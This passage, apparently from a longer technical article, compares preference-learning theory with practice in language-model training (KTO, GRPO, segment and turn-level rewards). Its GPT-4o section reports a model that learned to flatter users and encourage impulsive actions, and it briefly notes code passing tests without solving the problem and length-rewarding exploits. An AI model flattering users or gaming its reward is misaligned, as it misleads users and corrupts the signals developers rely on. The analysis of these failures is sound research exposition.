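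The system departs from the theory in how it explores. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks on different samples of the labels and showed people the clips on which the networks disagreed most. They used the disagreement only to choose clips. The agent got no bonus for trying uncertain behaviour, so none of the regret bounds applies to it. In some tasks, choosing clips this way led to worse results than picking them at random.

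Christiano and colleagues also tested segment length. In the robotics tasks, single frames would have needed many more comparisons to reach the same results as clips. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, while for longer clips the time grew in proportion to the length. They therefore used about the shortest clips for which the time was still proportional to length. The time a person needs to understand a scene is a practical reason not to ask about single steps, and the regret bounds have no term for it.

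People did not always judge a segment by the sum of its rewards. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, but people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. The agent trained on their labels did better than one trained on the game's own score with the same kind of algorithm. This result fits the idea that people judge a segment by how much it improves the agent's position, and in Enduro such judgements made learning easier.

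### Responses as trajectories

A language model writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The prompt is the starting state, each token is an action, and the next state is the text so far plus the new token. The complete response is the trajectory. The transitions are known and involve no chance, so the terms for unknown transitions drop out of the bounds. Return and segment regret also predict the same comparisons between complete responses to one prompt.

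The number of states is a much bigger obstacle. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{2500}$ possible responses of 500 tokens, so bounds that grow with the number of state-action pairs are useless. Only results for rewards with few parameters, or for a limited set of candidate rewards, could give a meaningful bound.

A typical training run shows how far practice is from even those results. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from language models with 3.8 or 8 billion parameters in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, using preference-700K, a mixture of public comparison data sets. They then trained the policy on these rewards with prompts from another data set and a small penalty for diverging from the initial model.

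| | Assumed in most regret bounds | Common in language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Link function | A known sigmoid that describes every label | The same sigmoid, fitted to answers from many people who may disagree |
| Reward class | Linear in $d$ known features, or a known set of candidates | A neural network with billions of parameters |
| Exploration | Bonuses or random draws based on uncertainty | Ordinary sampling from the current policy |
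| Coverage | New labels on the learner's own behaviour | A fixed set of labels, often on other models' responses |
| Number of labels | Grows with the number of episodes | Fixed in advance by the data set |
| Penalty for leaving a reference model | Usually none | Usually present, with a strength chosen by trial |

The rows on exploration and coverage matter most because together they change which theorems are relevant. Agnihotri and colleagues remark that developers usually collect preferences in fixed batches, train a reward model on them and then use it to guide learning. They consider it infeasible in practice to choose each new question for people during training. For a fixed batch, the offline results are the relevant ones. These call for a pessimistic learner, whereas the usual recipe maximises a single fitted reward and relies on the penalty for protection.

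That penalty is often weak. Yin and colleagues kept their software's default coefficient of 0.01, which corresponds to $\eta = 100$. Wu and colleagues' logarithmic regret bound for general preferences contains the factor $e^\eta$, which is about $3\times10^{43}$ at this setting, so the bound is too large to be useful.

The transitions are unknown again for language-model *agents*, which are programs that call tools, such as a search engine, and read the results. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models each tool result as a random observation that is added to the context for the next turn.

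### Learning from good and bad responses

Most work on language models uses comparisons, but approvals are easier to collect because a user can click thumbs up or thumbs down after reading a single response. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for training on such labels. The method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, is named after the psychologists who found that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

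Like DPO, KTO trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model. The implied reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_0$ the reference model. The reference point $z_0$ is the average implied reward over the policy's own responses, which equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)$. KTO minimises the average of

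$$\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if the label is good,}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big)\big] & \text{if the label is bad.}\end{cases}$$

The numbers $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the two kinds of label, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the sigmoid flattens.

The approval model of Du and colleagues fixes the reference point at a return of 0. In KTO, the reference point $z_0$ rises as the policy moves away from the initial model. This would keep approvals informative if people raised their standards in the same way, but there is no evidence that they do. In practice, KTO estimates $z_0$ from mismatched prompts and responses because sampling fresh responses would be slow, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased.

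*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes KTO as a variant of logistic regression, but the two methods treat surprising labels very differently. Suppose people call a response good although its score, $\beta(r-z_0)$, is −5. In logistic regression, the gradient that raises the score has size 0.993, close to the maximum of 1. In KTO it is 0.007, because the loss is flat there. KTO therefore almost ignores labels that strongly contradict the current policy. This protects it from mistaken labels, but Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that it may also ignore difficult examples that it needs.

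KTO also uses less of the information in repeated labels than logistic regression does. Suppose a share $p$ of people approve a response, the weights are equal and the reference point stays fixed. The average loss is then a constant minus $(2p-1)\,\sigma(s)$, where $s$ is the score, so it keeps falling as $s$ grows whenever $p$ exceeds one half. Neither a response with 60 per cent approval nor one with 99 per cent has a finite best score, although KTO pushes the second score up harder. Logistic regression would settle at scores of 0.4 and 4.6. Noisy labels can be used to estimate how much better one option is, and KTO loses part of this information in exchange for being less sensitive to errors.

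In the experiments, this was a good trade. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several methods and tested it on GSM8K, a set of mathematical reasoning problems:

| Method | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.0 |
| DPO, on pairs | 40.0 |
| KTO, both responses from each pair | 53.5 |
| KTO, one response from each pair | 50.0 |
| KTO with the logarithmic loss | 42.5 |

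The last row replaces KTO's loss with the logarithm used in logistic regression but keeps the reference point. This removes most of KTO's advantage, so the standard statistical loss was the weaker choice on this test. With another model and data set, KTO trained on only one response per prompt beat the reference answers 63 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for DPO. The 90 per cent error margins were nearly 4 points each, so the difference is only weak evidence that KTO is better.

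These results don't refute the bounds, which suggest that approvals are harder to learn from than comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues mostly made their labels from comparison data, by calling the preferred response good and the other bad. Half the labels are therefore good by construction, and the threshold between good and bad adjusts to each prompt. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could be much more one-sided. In one experiment, KTO still beat DPO with 90 per cent of the good examples removed. This made the labels unbalanced but not saturated, because the remaining ones still separated better responses from worse ones.

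Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the labels are approvals or disapprovals, especially if one kind is much more common. They expect DPO to work better when the data are comparisons with little noise and few contradictions.

### When approval rewarded flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels in an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

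OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included other changes, such as ones to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The company added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. The account therefore doesn't establish that the ratings alone caused the failure. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

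A small change in the weighting of reward signals can abruptly change a policy's behaviour, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 1.5 lower on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the main signal $1-w$, the flattering answer has the higher total once $w$ exceeds 0.4. A policy that fully maximises the total would switch from honesty to flattery at that point.

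Regret bounds account for random clicks, too few labels and saturation, but they assume that approval depends on the reward the developer cares about. That assumption seems to have failed in the GPT-4o update, where a learner with low regret on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback would have become flattering sooner.

Shi and colleagues' bound for imperfect sources allows for such errors. But if people consistently overrate flattery, the bound grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and labels from millions more users with the same tendency would not help.

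OpenAI's tests had the same weakness. Before the release, the company gave the new model to a small number of users, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage were positive. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and went ahead. Users who like flattery in training will also like it in a test, so agreement between the training feedback and the test results was weak evidence that the update was good.

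### One verdict for a long run

An agent may work for hours before anyone checks the result, so the learner has one label for hundreds of decisions. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) describes giving a single reward at the end of a run as common practice, and warns that it may provide noisy feedback in long runs.

In that paper's example of common practice, a run earns a reward of 1 only if its final answer is right and it has no formatting errors. This is close to the all-success outcome, and Ren and Xie showed that learning from that outcome can require exponentially many trajectories.

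When a program checks the answer and the format, the reward is one bit but not a human judgement. The same run always gets the same verdict, so checking it again gives no new information, and no sigmoid flattens the labels. If passing the check is the real goal, maximising the pass rate is the right objective. The check can still be wrong, for example if it accepts code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

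Pass-or-fail labels can also become uninformative. Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which runs the agent several times on the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward and divides by the spread. Suppose a task takes 50 turns, a run passes only if every turn is right, and the agent gets each turn right 90 per cent of the time. Only about 0.5 per cent of runs then pass, and in a group of eight, all eight fail about 96 per cent of the time. When that happens, every run has the same reward, so the learner gets no information about which runs were better.

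Even when some runs succeed, GRPO gives every turn in a run the same credit. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) contrasts this with methods that estimate a separate advantage for each turn. If only one of a run's 100 turns affects the outcome, the other 99 still contribute to the update. Assuming every turn adds independent noise of the same size, the total noise is about 10 times that of the decisive turn alone.

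### Experiments on finer rewards

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of rewarding agents that search Wikipedia to answer questions. The first rewards only the final answer. The second adds rewards for intermediate turns but gives the total at the end. The third gives each reward at the turn that earned it. The second and third have the same total, so comparing them isolates the effect of knowing which turn each reward came from.

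They tested all three with GRPO in a two-turn task, and with PPO (proximal policy optimisation) in a task of up to four turns. PPO differs from GRPO in that it also learns a value function, an estimate of the reward still to come. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers:

| | Final answer only | All rewards paid at the end | Rewards paid at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, two turns | 0% | 33.5% | 50.1% |
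| PPO, up to four turns | 43.2% | 42.9% | 44.7% |

With GRPO, turn-level rewards made a large difference. The model answered 4.7 per cent of the questions correctly before any training. Training destroyed that ability, and the agent no longer used the search tool successfully, so the zero in the first column doesn't mean that a final reward contains no information.

With PPO, the gain is less than 2 points, perhaps because the value function already spreads the credit for a final reward over earlier turns. This would fit Jia and colleagues' suggestion that algorithms, rather than missing information, cause most of the gap between outcome and step labels. But the two experiments also differ in their tasks and intermediate rewards, so the table isn't proof of this explanation. Formatting may also account for part of the gain, since the agent with turn-level rewards followed the required format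 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 89.5 per cent for the agent rewarded only for the final answer.

Turn-level rewards don't help if the learner treats each turn as a separate task. When Wei and colleagues trained on isolated turns with their own rewards, the average fell to 29.3 per cent. These agents often scored well on individual turns but badly on the final answer. Another language model judged the turns, so any systematic errors it made could also have affected the agents' training.

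The GRPO variant that gives a reward at each turn also has a practical limit. It needs several alternative continuations at every turn, so the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of turns. With eight alternatives and ten turns, it would need about 134 million runs ($8^9$) per question. The PPO variant avoids this, but Wei and colleagues didn't test it on anything close to an hour of work.

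Yin and colleagues asked a similar question about single responses. They kept human labels on whole responses but trained reward models that score responses in smaller units. Their segments are short phrases. A new one begins wherever the language model is very uncertain about the next token, on the assumption that words within a phrase are easier to predict. For the smaller of their two main model sizes, the results were:

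| Unit that receives a reward | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 27.1% | 31.3% | 7.46 |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.8% | 7.51 |
| Phrase | 31.1% | 34.0% | 7.65 |
| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% | 7.58 |

Phrases did best on all three tests, and they also beat whole responses and tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model. Using smaller units did not always help, since tokens did worse than whole responses on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests. Yin and colleagues explain that many tokens are fragments of words with no clear meaning of their own.

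The experiments neither confirm nor contradict the bounds on segment length, so this result doesn't support the idea that segments of medium length are best. The theory of Du and colleagues concerns the length of the segment that a person judges, and here people judged whole responses throughout. Wei and colleagues didn't vary the length of the segments that people judge either. Christiano and colleagues came closer to testing the theory with their clips, but they used comparisons, and the exponential benefit of short segments is a result about approvals.

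One detail of Yin and colleagues' work does match a prediction of the theory. Their reward model rates a response by the average of its phrase rewards, whereas the policy maximises their sum. Adding a constant to every phrase reward leaves the difference between two responses' averages unchanged, so the labels can't determine the constant, even when the responses differ in length. But a positive constant raises the sum more for longer responses, so the policy is rewarded for length. Yin and colleagues correct the rewards by subtracting the usual reward at each position and dividing by the usual spread. Without any such correction, responses were longer (2,446 characters instead of 2,257) and the length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval was lower (19.6 per cent instead of 31.1). The correction also changes the scale of the rewards, so the constant may not explain the whole effect.

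### How useful is the theory in practice?

The bounds may be too large to be useful in practice. For a delivery robot with 24 reward parameters, the guarantee in *Dueling RL* is uninformative until there are hundreds of millions of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues trained neural networks with far more parameters on 700 comparisons. The tasks people care about are evidently much easier than the worst case, and the bounds don't explain why. Networks also generalise from one example to another in ways that a list of known features doesn't describe.

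Some practical results go against what the theory suggests. Choosing clips by uncertainty sometimes made Christiano and colleagues' agents perform worse. Ethayarajh and colleagues got better results from a loss that discards information than from the standard one. They also replaced learned rewards with fixed rewards of +1 for preferred responses and −1 for the others, which matched DPO for every model except the largest, with 30 billion parameters. Careful reward estimation may therefore matter less than the theory implies.

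The theory is useful because it explains failures and suggests what data would fix them, and it doesn't need accurate constants to do so. For example, an agent trained only on early clips fails because those clips don't cover its later behaviour. Comparing new responses with those of a much weaker model gives little information. Chen and colleagues' language-model experiments are consistent with this, though the effect was small. Saturation is also easy to check for. If 98 per cent of labels are approvals, detecting a given small difference in reward takes about 13 times as many labels as when 50 per cent are, so comparing good responses with each other is probably a better use of people's time.

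In its research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls for more work of this kind, namely theoretical models of what makes reward modelling difficult. The agenda distinguishes errors in human judgement from errors the reward model makes when generalising from correct labels.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. When a new policy scores well, a developer can ask the original labellers to judge its behaviour. If they dislike what the reward model rates highly, the model has generalised badly, and more labels on the new behaviour should help. In Pong, anyone watching the endless volleys could have seen the problem. If the labellers like the behaviour but careful experts don't, more labels from the same people will only reinforce the error. The GPT-4o update looked like the second case before its release, because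 users rated it positively while some expert testers had doubts.
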